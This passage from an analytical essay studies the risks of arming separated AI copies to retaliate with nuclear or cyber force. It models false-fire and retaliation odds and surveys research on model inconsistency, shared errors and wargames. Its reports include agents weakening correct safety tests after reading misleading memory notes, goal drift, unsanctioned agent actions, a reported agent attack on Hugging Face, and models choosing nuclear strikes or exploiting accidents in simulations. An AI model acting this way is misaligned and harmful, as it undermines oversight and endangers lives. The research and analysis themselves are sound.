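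The copies could be more useful to an owner without a nuclear arsenal, such as an AI system or a state that can retaliate only by cyberattack. Such an owner cannot rely on a general fear of nuclear war and may need the higher R that independent copies provide. It would also find it hardest to prove that the threat exists.

### What the owner can decide in advance

The owner can still change the risk before the link fails. Pauly and McDermott observe that leaders make accidents more likely when they delegate more authority, keep more weapons and more mobile ones, or do without locks. The table shows similar changes to ten independent copies, using only illustrative assumptions.

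| Design | R | F |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies, no changes | 40% | 1.0% |
| Five copies | 23% | 0.5% |
| Ten copies with orders to hold fire in silence | 11% | 0.1% |
| Ten copies with orders to assume an attack | 88% | 9.6% |
| Ten copies, armed only after they agree there is a crisis | 32% | 0.02% |
| Ten copies with a three-day wait | 23% | 0.1% |

Arming fewer copies lowers both R and F. In a crisis the owner can raise the risk by arming more copies, but it cannot disarm any of them after they lose contact.

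*What silence means.* If the owner orders the copies to hold fire unless they have strong evidence of an attack besides the silence, they might be as cautious as those described earlier, each with a q of 0.01%. An order to assume an attack might raise q to 1% and, on the same bell curve, p to 19%. With Y at 99, assuming an attack would cause more false fires than the owner can accept, and with X at 4, holding fire would leave R too low to deter. The owner cannot change either order until contact returns.

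*Spread of triggers.* Suppose the owner retrains the copies so that every trigger lies between 55 and 65 instead of between 30 and 90. An act rated 40, which used to carry an 84% risk of retaliation, now carries none, while an act rated 59 still brings retaliation more than 99% of the time. The owner is less likely to start a war by accident over a minor incident, but it no longer deters minor violations. The spread, too, can't be changed once the copies separate.

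*Agreement before separation.* The owner could arm the copies only if most of them had agreed, while they could still communicate, that a serious crisis was under way. They would then not need to vote after the link failed. The table assumes that one accidental blackout in 50 happens during such a crisis and that a fifth of violations come without warning. The risk would rise and fall with the crisis, as it does with the military alerts in Schelling's example. But copies that lose contact while armed stay armed, and for that blackout F is still 1.0%.

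The owner might also try to use the link as a control, cutting it to frighten the adversary and restoring it when he gives way. But the adversary would know that the owner could restore it at any time. Schelling warned that when the threatener can undo a risky step, the enemy may stand firm and wait for him to back down. The deliberate cuts would also change how the copies interpret silence. When faults break the link only once in ten years, as in the earlier example, about one blackout in a hundred comes from an attack. If the owner also cuts the link once a year, the figure falls to about one in 1,100, and a sensible copy will learn to treat silence as much weaker evidence of an attack.

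The owner could impose a waiting period, forbidding the copies to fire until they have been out of contact for three days. The table is based on the assumptions that the owner can repair nine out of ten accidental blackouts in that time and that an attacker would destroy half of the copies. Under these assumptions, F falls much further than R.

Waiting also gives the adversary a way to back down. If he caused the blackout by jamming, he can stop before the three days are up, and the owner can then reach its copies. In the earlier example, continuing from a blackout to the violation added only about half a percentage point to his danger, too little to deter him. If he can escape the danger of the blackout by ending the jamming, continuing adds about 3.4 points, which is enough to deter him. The owner still cannot adjust the risk, but the adversary can lower it by withdrawing, as Schelling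 wanted. He has no way out if he has destroyed the relay stations, or if the blackout came from a failure in the owner's power supply.

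## Whether copies of an AI system disagree, and whether they err together

The figures for these designs depend on ten copies judging independently, which nobody seems to have tested in copies with the power to retaliate. But researchers have given a language model the same crisis many times, left identical agents alone to see how they develop, and counted how often AI systems make the same mistake. Their results suggest that copies would often disagree, though less often than independent judges would.

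### The same crisis, asked five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts, each in several versions with different countries and levels of pressure. The model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers gave each model every prompt five times.

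All five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did this on 13% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 42%. Most of the nuclear answers were threats, and each model recommended actually using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its responses.

The runs were still far from independent. GLM-4.7 chose a nuclear option 23% of the time. If it had done so at random, whatever the scenario, its five runs would have mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers on about 73% of prompts, but the actual figure was 34%. For ERNIE 4.5, which chose a nuclear option 8% of the time, the same calculation gives 34%, and the actual figure was 17%. Both models therefore contradicted themselves about half as often as they would have if each run had been independent of the scenario. (The comparison is rough, because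 the two published rates weight the scenarios differently.)

A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in a crisis and also recommended nuclear use most often, so an owner who chose a model for its consistency might get ten copies that all fire at once.

The models in this test were advising a government. They had no orders to retaliate and had not been running for long. The researchers shuffled the options before each run, so the prompts were not identical, but the order had little effect on the crisis answers.

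An earlier test, reported in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024), let models answer in their own words. The researchers described a crisis in the Taiwan Strait to five models and collected recommendations from each in batches of 20. They scored every pair of answers for difference in meaning, with 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. For comparison, replacing words in a text with synonyms gave a score of about 0.08, and changing its meaning gave about 0.37. By this measure, all five models gave answers that differed in substance.

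One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first answer recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended faster delivery of automated defences and letting sailors use flares and sound cannon. Both are fairly cautious, so a high score does not show that a model would fire in one run and hold back in the next. The answers also became more alike once the models had to respond to a specific incident, and copies that only had to choose whether to fire might be more consistent still.

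### Why identical copies give different answers

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness a language model uses when it picks each piece of text. At zero, the model always picks the most likely piece. Copies would still sometimes disagree even if their owner set them all to zero.

Small numerical differences would remain, because computers round numbers as they add them, and adding them in a different order can give a slightly different result. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that the order can depend on how many requests a machine is handling at once, and that software which avoids the problem is coming into use. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found at least four times as much instability when numbers were stored in a coarse format as in a finer one. But according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026),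 this noise has little effect when a model is nearly certain of its next piece of text, and the most effect when the probability of that piece is between 20% and 80%. Rounding alone is therefore unlikely to change the decision of a copy that is almost sure what to do.

The owner has less control over what each copy reads. When Shrivastava and colleagues reworded their crisis without changing its meaning and set the temperature to zero, three of the four models tested gave answers that varied about as much as they had with the original wording at a temperature of 0.2. The language of the prompt can matter too. Jensen and colleagues report in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Ten separated copies would share their instructions, but their sensor reports would differ in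 much more than wording.

Unclear orders make this worse. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave agents the same task repeatedly and found that they usually picked the same software tools in the same order but varied the details they gave those tools. Ambiguous tasks made the details 28% less consistent. The order given to the ten copies is also ambiguous, as the jamming at site 9 showed. Yagubyan's result also suggests that copies might agree to retaliate but choose different targets.

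### Copies with different pasts

Copies can also come to differ through experience. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on identical simulated islands for 30 hours. The agents could not reach each other or the internet. Every hour the researchers restored the islands and started new sessions, but each agent kept its note files.

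The agents did many of the same things, but their histories differed. Eight of the 13 recorded climbing the island's highest point. One never recorded the jump needed to reach the raised platforms and spent most of its time laying out patterns on the ground. Another recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed, and only later found that it could. The agents rarely deleted anything they had written.

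This study is the closest published match to separated copies. The agents began with the same weights, instructions and surroundings, so chance and their own choices were enough to make them diverge. However, the researchers had told the agents that they were curious and easily bored and had given them no task, which probably encouraged variety. Copies with one strict order and little to do might diverge less.

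Notes from harmless events can later mislead an agent. Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and several versions of Claude. Some agents had correctly repaired outdated software tests, and their notes on those repairs later led agents to weaken correct tests that were catching broken safeguards. Similarly, the copy at site 5, whose log contains three outages caused by maintenance, might dismiss a fourth caused by an attack. A copy with three hostile incidents in its log might mistake a maintenance outage for an attack. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) found that giving one agent another's memories was enough to change its behaviour.

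An agent may also drift away from its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents managing a simulated hedge fund mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but often abandoned it after being given the records of weaker agents that had drifted. In *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier evaluation of goal drift, all the agents tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and put them under pressure. Newer models may therefore drift less, but if an owner installed one at an old site and kept the previous model's log, the new model might drift as the old one did.

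Ordinary reading can change a model's answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about political issues before and after they read long texts on politics. Grok 4 changed its stated position 27% of the time and GPT-5 13.5%. GPT-5 changed its position 55% of the time after debating moral and safety questions with another model. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. A separated copy has no one to debate with, but it might still receive broadcasts, including propaganda meant to influence it.

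### Mistakes that copies share

A copy that must either fire or hold can be wrong in only one way about any given event, so the important question for the model is whether the copies are wrong about the same events.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested whether pairs of agents fail together, in 18,000 trials where the second agent took over the first one's work. When both agents ran the same model, both failed in 90% of the trials in which either failed. If the two fail equally often, adding the second agent raises the chance of at least one failure by only about 5%. If failures were rare and independent, adding it would nearly double that chance.

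The second agent may have inherited some of its errors from the first agent's work. But the two failed together less often when the researchers replaced one with a different model, so shared weights probably explain part of the result. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single unusual situation could trigger a failure in every agent built on the same model.

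Some mistakes are so stable that repeating the question does not expose them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer in its most likely response and in 15 random samples. If ten copies of a model prone to such an error judged the same evidence, they would probably all make it.

Reasoning can make errors more alike. The Qwen3 models can answer at once or write out their reasoning first, using the same weights. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) collected eight answers to each of 1,171 questions in both modes, from two sizes of model. On all five question sets, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often when the model reasoned. For the smaller model on a set of difficult science questions, the match rate rose from 65% to 77%.

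In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They split each model's errors into a part that repeats from run to run and a part that varies, and the varying part made up a larger share when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Both findings can be true, because Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared shorter reasoning with longer. Copies might make the same mistake about a simple event but different mistakes about a strange one that they have to think about for a long time.

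Hägele and colleagues also combined repeated answers from the model o4-mini. The varying part of the error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the repeating part stayed the same. This suggests that each site could hold its own vote, with no link to other sites, by running its copy five times on the same evidence and firing only if at least three runs favoured it. If chance alone makes a copy retaliate in 5% of runs, the vote would reduce this to about 0.1%. The owner would avoid nearly all false fires from random sampling, but would also lose the random retaliation that raises R.

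Installing different models at different sites would help less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors.

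Giving reviewers separate evidence may reduce shared errors more than giving them different models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers, any two of whom could approve an unsafe action. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved it 97.3% of the time, and giving them different models lowered this only to 96.8%. With separate sources of evidence, the figure fell to 6.7%. The researchers programmed how the reviewers would fail, so the numbers are not measurements of real AI systems.

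In the same simulation, separate evidence raised disagreement among the reviewers from 26% to 91%. This protected them because they decided by vote, so one misled reviewer could not act alone. Separate evidence is risky when there is no vote, because a separated copy that is misled can act on its own.

Two cases from 2026 are closer to real deployments but provide little evidence about independent copies. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but the runs covered more than one model. In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents were exchanging messages, so the case is evidence of how agents can influence one another rather than how they judge alone.

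### What this means for the retaliation and false-fire chances

Two copies with the same evidence may draw their answers independently and still tend to make the same mistakes, because some situations mislead every copy. How much danger extra copies add depends on how the misleading situations are spread. The figures in the table are illustrative. In each row, a single copy has an average false-fire chance of 0.1% per blackout.

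| Blackouts with misleading evidence | Chance that each copy fires in them | F with 10 copies | F with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.65% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 500 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The earlier figures for independent copies correspond to the top row. The bottom row describes an error that every copy always makes. The crisis tests suggest something in between, since the scenario clearly influenced the answers but did not fully determine them. The tests cannot show which row is right for false fires, because a mistake that happens once in a thousand blackouts is much rarer than anything they measured.

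The same reasoning applies to R. If the same few violations convinced every copy, an owner that counted on independent copies to raise R to 40% would have a much weaker threat than it thought.

Copies may also become more independent with age. In the earlier example of ten copies that share one judgement 80% of the time, R was about 12% and F about 0.28%. If years of separate experience reduced that 80% to 20%, R would rise to about 33% and F to about 0.82%, even if no copy had become more inclined to fire. An owner that tested the copies only when they were new would underestimate both R and F.

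The owner could slow this by restoring every copy's original memory whenever the link works. But the copy at site 5 would then lose the record of maintenance faults that gives it a good reason to stay calm.

### How to measure the triggers

No published study seems to have measured how what triggers AI copies to retaliate changes over a long separation. Researchers could measure this without real weapons by giving several hundred copies of one model the same order to retaliate and a simulated weapon each, then running them through months or years of simulated time.

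The copies would form three groups. Each copy in the first group would start every day with its original memory. Copies in the second would keep their memories but receive the same sensor data at every site. Copies in the third would keep their memories and receive data from their own sites. Comparing the groups would show how much of the disagreement comes from random sampling, from accumulated memory and from different evidence.

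At regular intervals, the researchers would duplicate each copy, including its memory, and run the duplicate through test blackouts. These would include real violations, ordinary faults and ambiguous events such as deliberate jamming. The original would never encounter the tests, so they could not affect its later behaviour. Running each test several times on the same duplicate would separate a copy's random variation from lasting differences between copies. The researchers could then count how often at least one copy in a group of ten fired, without assuming anything about independence.

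Showing that F was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 different blackouts without a false fire, ten times as many as the earlier test for 1%. Testing more copies on the same few blackouts would not be enough, because all the copies might handle those correctly but make the same mistake in a blackout the researchers had left out.

The results would apply only to the model tested. When Jensen and colleagues compared their eight models in pairs, 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly in how they answered the crisis scenarios. An owner who replaced the copies with a newer model would have to run the experiment again.

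## How each side would act if it knew the copies might disagree

Even with results from such an experiment, the adversary and the owner would have to decide what to do about the copies. The adversary can hold back, test the copies with small violations, try to destroy them, or help the owner regain contact with them. The owner shares the danger and may give way first.

### Holding back is not safe either

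This example again has ten independent copies, with a link that fails by accident once a month. The table shows the chance that the copies retaliate against the adversary within a year. The simplified arithmetic uses the earlier illustrative probabilities and ignores anything the adversary might gain.

| What the adversary does | Chance of retaliation within a year |
|---|---|
| Holds back | 11% |
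| Commits one violation during a blackout | 46% |
| Strikes and leaves one copy, which is 5% likely to retaliate | 5% |
| Strikes and leaves one copy, which is 50% likely to retaliate | 50% |
| Helps the owner build a link that fails once in ten years | 0.1% |

The violation adds about 35 percentage points to the adversary's risk of war, so he will not commit it if he thinks war is 99 times as bad as success is good. Even if he refrains, he still faces the 11% risk, and the same fear of war gives him a reason to get rid of that risk by doing something about the copies.

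### Small violations

An adversary who wants to take a little at a time would do best to leave the link alone. While it works, the owner can hold the copies back, so the adversary is again betting that the owner will not choose mutual ruin. The copies deter him only as far as he fears a blackout before the dispute ends. In a month-long dispute, a blackout is likely if the link fails about once a month, but the chance is less than 1% if it fails once in ten years. More reliable links therefore reduce false fires but also leave the adversary freer to commit violations that don't damage the link.

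If the adversary probes during a blackout, each step is more dangerous than the last. Suppose, as before, that each of the ten copies has a trigger somewhere between 30 and 90 on a scale of severity, and that he raises the severity of his acts one point at a time. The step from 30 to 31 has a 15% chance of setting off a copy. If he reaches 60 without retaliation, the next step carries a 29% chance, and at 75 it carries 50%. The risk rises because the range where the triggers can lie shrinks with each step, so each remaining point is more likely to contain one. This is like Schelling's steepening slope. An adversary would stop at 30 if he knew the range, but otherwise he could learn it only by risking retaliation.

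A long quiet period may also mislead him. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In one game limited to 20 turns, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained for 18 turns. Its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, forecast an all-out conventional attack on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline than in those without, but the crises also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation. If an owner let each copy's authority to fire expire after a set time, the copies would face a deadline too, and their earlier calm might be a poor guide to what they would do as it approached.

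### When a first strike looks safer than waiting

Suppose a surprise attack would destroy nine of the ten copies, and the survivor would have a 5% chance of retaliating. Striking would then look less than half as dangerous as waiting a year. But if the strike raised that chance to 50%, striking would be more than four times as dangerous as waiting. This comparison leaves out the owner's other forces, its allies, the people the attack would kill and the chance that the survivor fires by mistake later.

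The adversary would find it hard to know which figure to believe. An attack on ten sites would probably produce clearer evidence than most violations do, but a surviving copy could not contact the other sites to check whether they still existed. If 5% and 50% were the only possibilities, the adversary would have to be about 86% sure of the 5% figure before striking looked safer. He would also have to be confident of destroying at least eight copies, because three survivors with a 5% chance each would carry a combined risk of 14%.

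Disagreement among the copies is part of what makes the strike tempting. Ten copies that always agree have only a 1.2% chance of a false fire each year, so waiting is safer than striking and leaving even one survivor with a 5% chance of retaliating. If the copies judge independently, waiting becomes almost ten times as dangerous, while the risk from a lone survivor stays the same.

The adversary's choice also depends on how far ahead he looks. After almost six years, the danger from ten independent copies passes 50%, so even a strike that provoked the survivor could look no worse than waiting. However, he can wait a year before deciding whether to launch a strike he cannot take back, and the owner may have repaired the link by then.

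The owner can work all this out too. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how a small chance of attack can grow even if neither side wants a war. If one side might strike out of fear, the other has a reason to strike before it does, and knowing this makes the first side more afraid. Schelling called this a "multiplier" effect and asked whether it could trap two players who reasoned correctly and understood their predicament.

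Separated copies could take part in this spiral without receiving any message. In the earlier example with monthly faults, an attack caused about one blackout in 12,000. If fear of the copies made the adversary 20 times as likely to attack, an attack would cause about one in 600. A copy that understood this fear would have good reason to treat silence as stronger evidence of an attack. That would make the copy more likely to fire by mistake, which would give the adversary more reason to fear it.

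How far the spiral goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose every percentage point added to the false-fire chance makes the adversary 0.5 points more likely to strike, and every point added to the chance of a strike makes a false fire 0.5 points more likely. If bad news then adds 3 points to the false-fire chance, the adversary becomes 1.5 points more likely to strike, which adds another 0.75 points to the false-fire chance, and so on. The increases get smaller, and the false-fire chance ends up 4 points higher in total. If each reaction were 0.9 points instead of 0.5, the same news would add almost 16 points.

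The owner could weaken the spiral by telling the copies to assume a fixed chance of attack, whatever they believe about the adversary's state of mind. But the copies would then underestimate the danger if the adversary had become more likely to strike.

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players about weaknesses that hackers could exploit in nuclear command systems. They tested whether uncertainty about technology leads to early attacks or restraint, and whether certainty leads to aggressive campaigns against the enemy's weapons. The games suggested that uncertainty and fear about these weaknesses gave players no immediate incentive to strike first.

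Players with an advantage were less restrained. Schwartz and Horowitz report that, in the same wargames, many players who could exploit a weakness in the opponent's command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

The result about fear suggests that an adversary who merely worries about ten hidden copies may do nothing. The result about exploits suggests that one who thinks he has found a way to disable eight of them may be tempted to use it before the owner fixes the flaw. The comparison is loose, though, because fear about hacked command systems is not quite the same as fear that an enemy's machines will fire by mistake.

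Spreading the copies out can weaken some of these temptations and strengthen others. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command systems can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled networks make inadvertent or accidental use more likely. If the copies are at ten separate sites, the adversary can't destroy them all by hitting one bunker, but he has a new reason to attack if he fears accidents enough.

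### Helping the owner regain contact

Helping the owner is far safer for the adversary than striking the copies. He could stop jamming, let repair ships through, or offer the owner a channel on one of his satellites. As the table shows, a reliable link would remove almost all of his yearly risk, and a strike would come close to that only if it destroyed every copy.

The adversary would also benefit from helping to restore the owner's contact with its copies, because the owner would again have to choose whether to retaliate and might shrink from doing so. For the same reason, the owner may not want the adversary's help during a dispute. Both sides would gain from a better link in peacetime, so they would do well to agree on repairs before a dispute begins.

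The help would also have to be safe for the owner to accept. A repair crew that learned where the sites were would make a later strike easier. Messages are less of a problem, because the owner could sign them with a secret cryptographic key, and the adversary could then carry them but not alter them undetected. Each message would also need a date or serial number. Otherwise the adversary could replay an old message saying that all was well during an attack.

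The case for a first strike is weaker if the owner is willing to accept help, because the adversary has a safer way to reduce the danger. It is strongest if the owner refuses help and keeps its copies armed.

### An owner afraid of its own copies

The adversary could also use the copies against their owner. Suppose he threatens to jam the link unless the owner gives up a disputed island. Each blackout carries a 1.0% chance of a false fire, and the resulting war would hurt both sides. If the owner thinks the war would be 999 times as bad as losing the island, accepting even one blackout would be about ten times as bad as giving way. An adversary who dreads the war only 99 times as much as he wants the island would find one blackout barely worth the risk.

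The adversary's threat to jam communications fits Schelling's theory better than the owner's threat does. The adversary can reduce the danger by ending the jamming if the owner gives way, but during an accidental blackout the owner cannot tell its copies that the adversary has given way. So the adversary may have better control over the risk the copies create than the owner that built them does.

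In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) also finds that shared risk can hurt the side making the threat. In the paper's formal model of deterrence, a defender and a challenger both have nuclear weapons and want the same territory. The defender decides how strong an army to build. The challenger then decides whether to move against the territory, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight or give up the territory. Neither side starts a nuclear war on purpose, but any fighting may turn into one.

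The model includes a hazard rate, n, which is the chance per unit of time that the fighting turns nuclear if it has not yet ended. Schram says that n is higher when the countries' launch decisions are more decentralised or automated. Launch decisions made by separated copies would be both decentralised and automated.

To deter the challenger, the defender needs an army whose chance of winning is at least as large as each of these two amounts:

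1 − αv<sub>D</sub>/(c<sub>D</sub> + nN<sub>D</sub>)

αv<sub>C</sub>/(c<sub>C</sub> + nN<sub>C</sub>)

Here v is the value of the territory, c the loss from fighting per unit of time and N the loss in a nuclear exchange, for the defender (D) or the challenger (C). The number α measures how quickly ordinary fighting tends to end. The defender is willing to fight if its army meets the upper requirement, and fighting is not worthwhile for the challenger if that army meets the lower one. A higher n raises the upper requirement and reduces the lower one, because both sides become more afraid to fight.

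To illustrate the result with made-up numbers, suppose both sides have the same values and costs, with α and c equal to 1, and the added nuclear risk imposes a cost of 1/6 on each side per unit of time.

| Value of the territory | Chance of winning needed without nuclear risk | With nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 66% |

When the territory is worth 0.7, the defender is already willing to fight and only has to deter the challenger, so the nuclear risk lets it manage with a weaker army. When the territory is worth 0.4, the challenger is easy to deter, but the defender may not think the territory is worth the nuclear risk. It then needs a stronger army to make its willingness to fight believable, and if that army is too expensive, it gives up the territory.

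Schram suggests that nuclear risk helped the West protect West Germany, which both sides valued highly. But in Vietnam, using small nuclear weapons would have increased the danger of a larger nuclear war and might have made the United States less willing to fight. So copies that might disagree might help their owner protect its capital city but weaken its promise to defend a minor ally. In Schram's model, more nuclear risk always makes war less likely, but sometimes only because the defender gives in to the challenger.

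In the model, the defender also has a reason to keep any fighting short. When n is 0.1 and α is 1, a conflict between evenly matched armies has a 2.4% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If the defender has a 90% chance of winning, that chance falls to 0.9% because the conflict is likely to end sooner. The defender therefore uses more force under some conditions than it would without the nuclear risk, and under others uses less and accepts a quick defeat.

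Schram's main example is Hungary in 1956. Soviet leaders worried that the revolution there might lead to a confrontation with the West, yet they sent 30,000 troops to surround Budapest and crushed the revolution in about eight days. This fits the model, but Soviet leaders also feared that the revolution would spread, which was reason enough to hurry.

In the model, only the defender chooses how much force to use. An adversary planning a violation might follow similar reasoning and try to finish before a blackout began, but Schram did not model that. He also left out nuclear risk that arises when nobody is fighting, and says the model therefore does not cover the Cuban missile crisis. Separated copies can fire in peacetime, so an owner has more reason to back down, or not to arm them at all, than the model implies.

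### Whether an automated threat makes people hold back

Schram's players calculate their risks exactly, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz asked real people how they would respond to a threat that a machine would carry out. Their participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he was vague about what he would do. In others, he said that Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon, with either Putin making the decision or an AI system launching automatically.

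The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British participants. After the vague warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for defying the threat fell from 54% to 45%. Automation raised the average estimate of how likely Russia was to carry out the explicit threat by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed defying Putin from 10.9% to 20%.

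The later results were less consistent. The second study, with about 1,060 members of the public, left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant. The third study, with 117 members of Parliament, found almost the opposite. The MPs put the probability of nuclear use at 39.1% with automation and 38.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat.

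Schwartz and Horowitz also asked whether Russia might use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO obeyed. Those answers correspond roughly to the false-fire chance F, and the answers about defiance correspond to R. In the first study automation raised the perceived chance of an accident by about 13 points, slightly more than it raised the perceived chance of retaliation. Among MPs, the gap between the two chances was about 12 points when Putin would decide and 11 points when the machine would. (The comparison is rough, since the researchers did not design the questions for it.)

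If people weighed only the risk that defiance would add, automation should not have made them more cautious in either study. They may have paid more attention to the danger of defying Putin than to the danger of obeying him. If so, an owner that wants to deter might succeed even when the gap between R and F is narrow. But everyone would be worse off if owners relied on this, since they might accept a high F because it did not seem to weaken the threat.

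Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters if the threat was automated. If uncertainty was the reason, copies that disagree might make them even more cautious.

But the participants faced one apparently dependable machine, with a clear trigger that NATO could avoid, and intelligence agencies had confirmed that Russia had switched it on. An adversary of the ten copies would have none of these certainties. The researchers also asked about defying or obeying the threat, but not about destroying the machine, so the results are little evidence about the temptation to strike first. Compared with the vague warning, explicit threats made the public more willing to increase military spending significantly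 and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. This suggests that a country may obey the copies at first while building the means to attack them later.

### Accidents between AI decision-makers

If the owner or the adversary were an AI system, or relied on one for advice, surveys of people might be a poor guide. Payne simulated crises between AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and included accidents. Each turn, a model announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from it. If the action was nuclear signalling or anything more severe, the simulation had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance was higher if the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. The simulation disclosed the accident only to the model whose action was replaced, and the opponent saw only the more severe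 action.

Accidents happened in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in a crisis where both sides had been told that whoever struck first would probably survive. The other two cases were accidents that happened after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war, in one game and a campaign of several nuclear strikes, three steps below, in the other. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he says repeatedly in the main text that it did not.

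Threats rarely made the other side retreat. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions after which he could observe the opponent's next move. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of these actions, and after 18% of those that were actual nuclear strikes or something more severe. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

These results suggest haste, but the rules of the game probably encouraged it. The side that acted more severely gained territory. Threats of a strategic nuclear strike counted for much less unless somebody had already used a nuclear weapon, so a model had a reason to use one. The instructions also stressed the danger of looking weak. In one game about fear of a first strike, however, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it de-escalated.

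The accidents also differed from those of separated copies because they could happen only to a model that had already chosen a nuclear-level action. Each side could therefore lower its own risk through restraint. So although the game is a fair test of Schelling's slope, it is poorly suited to testing a danger that continues after both sides have stopped.

Payne's accidents are most useful for thinking about what happens after a copy fires by mistake. The adversary knows he committed no violation, so he has to decide whether the owner meant to attack him. If the copies judge independently, a mistaken strike will almost always come from only one of the ten sites, while a deliberate attack would probably involve more than one. An adversary who knows the copies disagree therefore has good reason to believe the owner when it says the strike was an accident. If the copies always agreed, all ten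 would fire at once, and the mistake would look exactly like a planned attack. Knowing that the copies disagree might therefore stop an accident from becoming a general war.

An owner could abuse that trust by ordering a single strike and blaming a copy. The models in Payne's games could publicly admit their accidents, but some tried to exploit them instead. GPT-5.2 noted that an accident might make its opponent think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure its gains. An adversary who expected this might retaliate for a lone strike even if he thought it was probably an accident, to stop the owner from using the excuse again. To avoid retaliation, the owner would need evidence the adversary could check, such as a sealed record from the site of what the copy had observed and decided. The owner would have to let the adversary examine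 it within hours, using a procedure they had agreed on before any copy fired.
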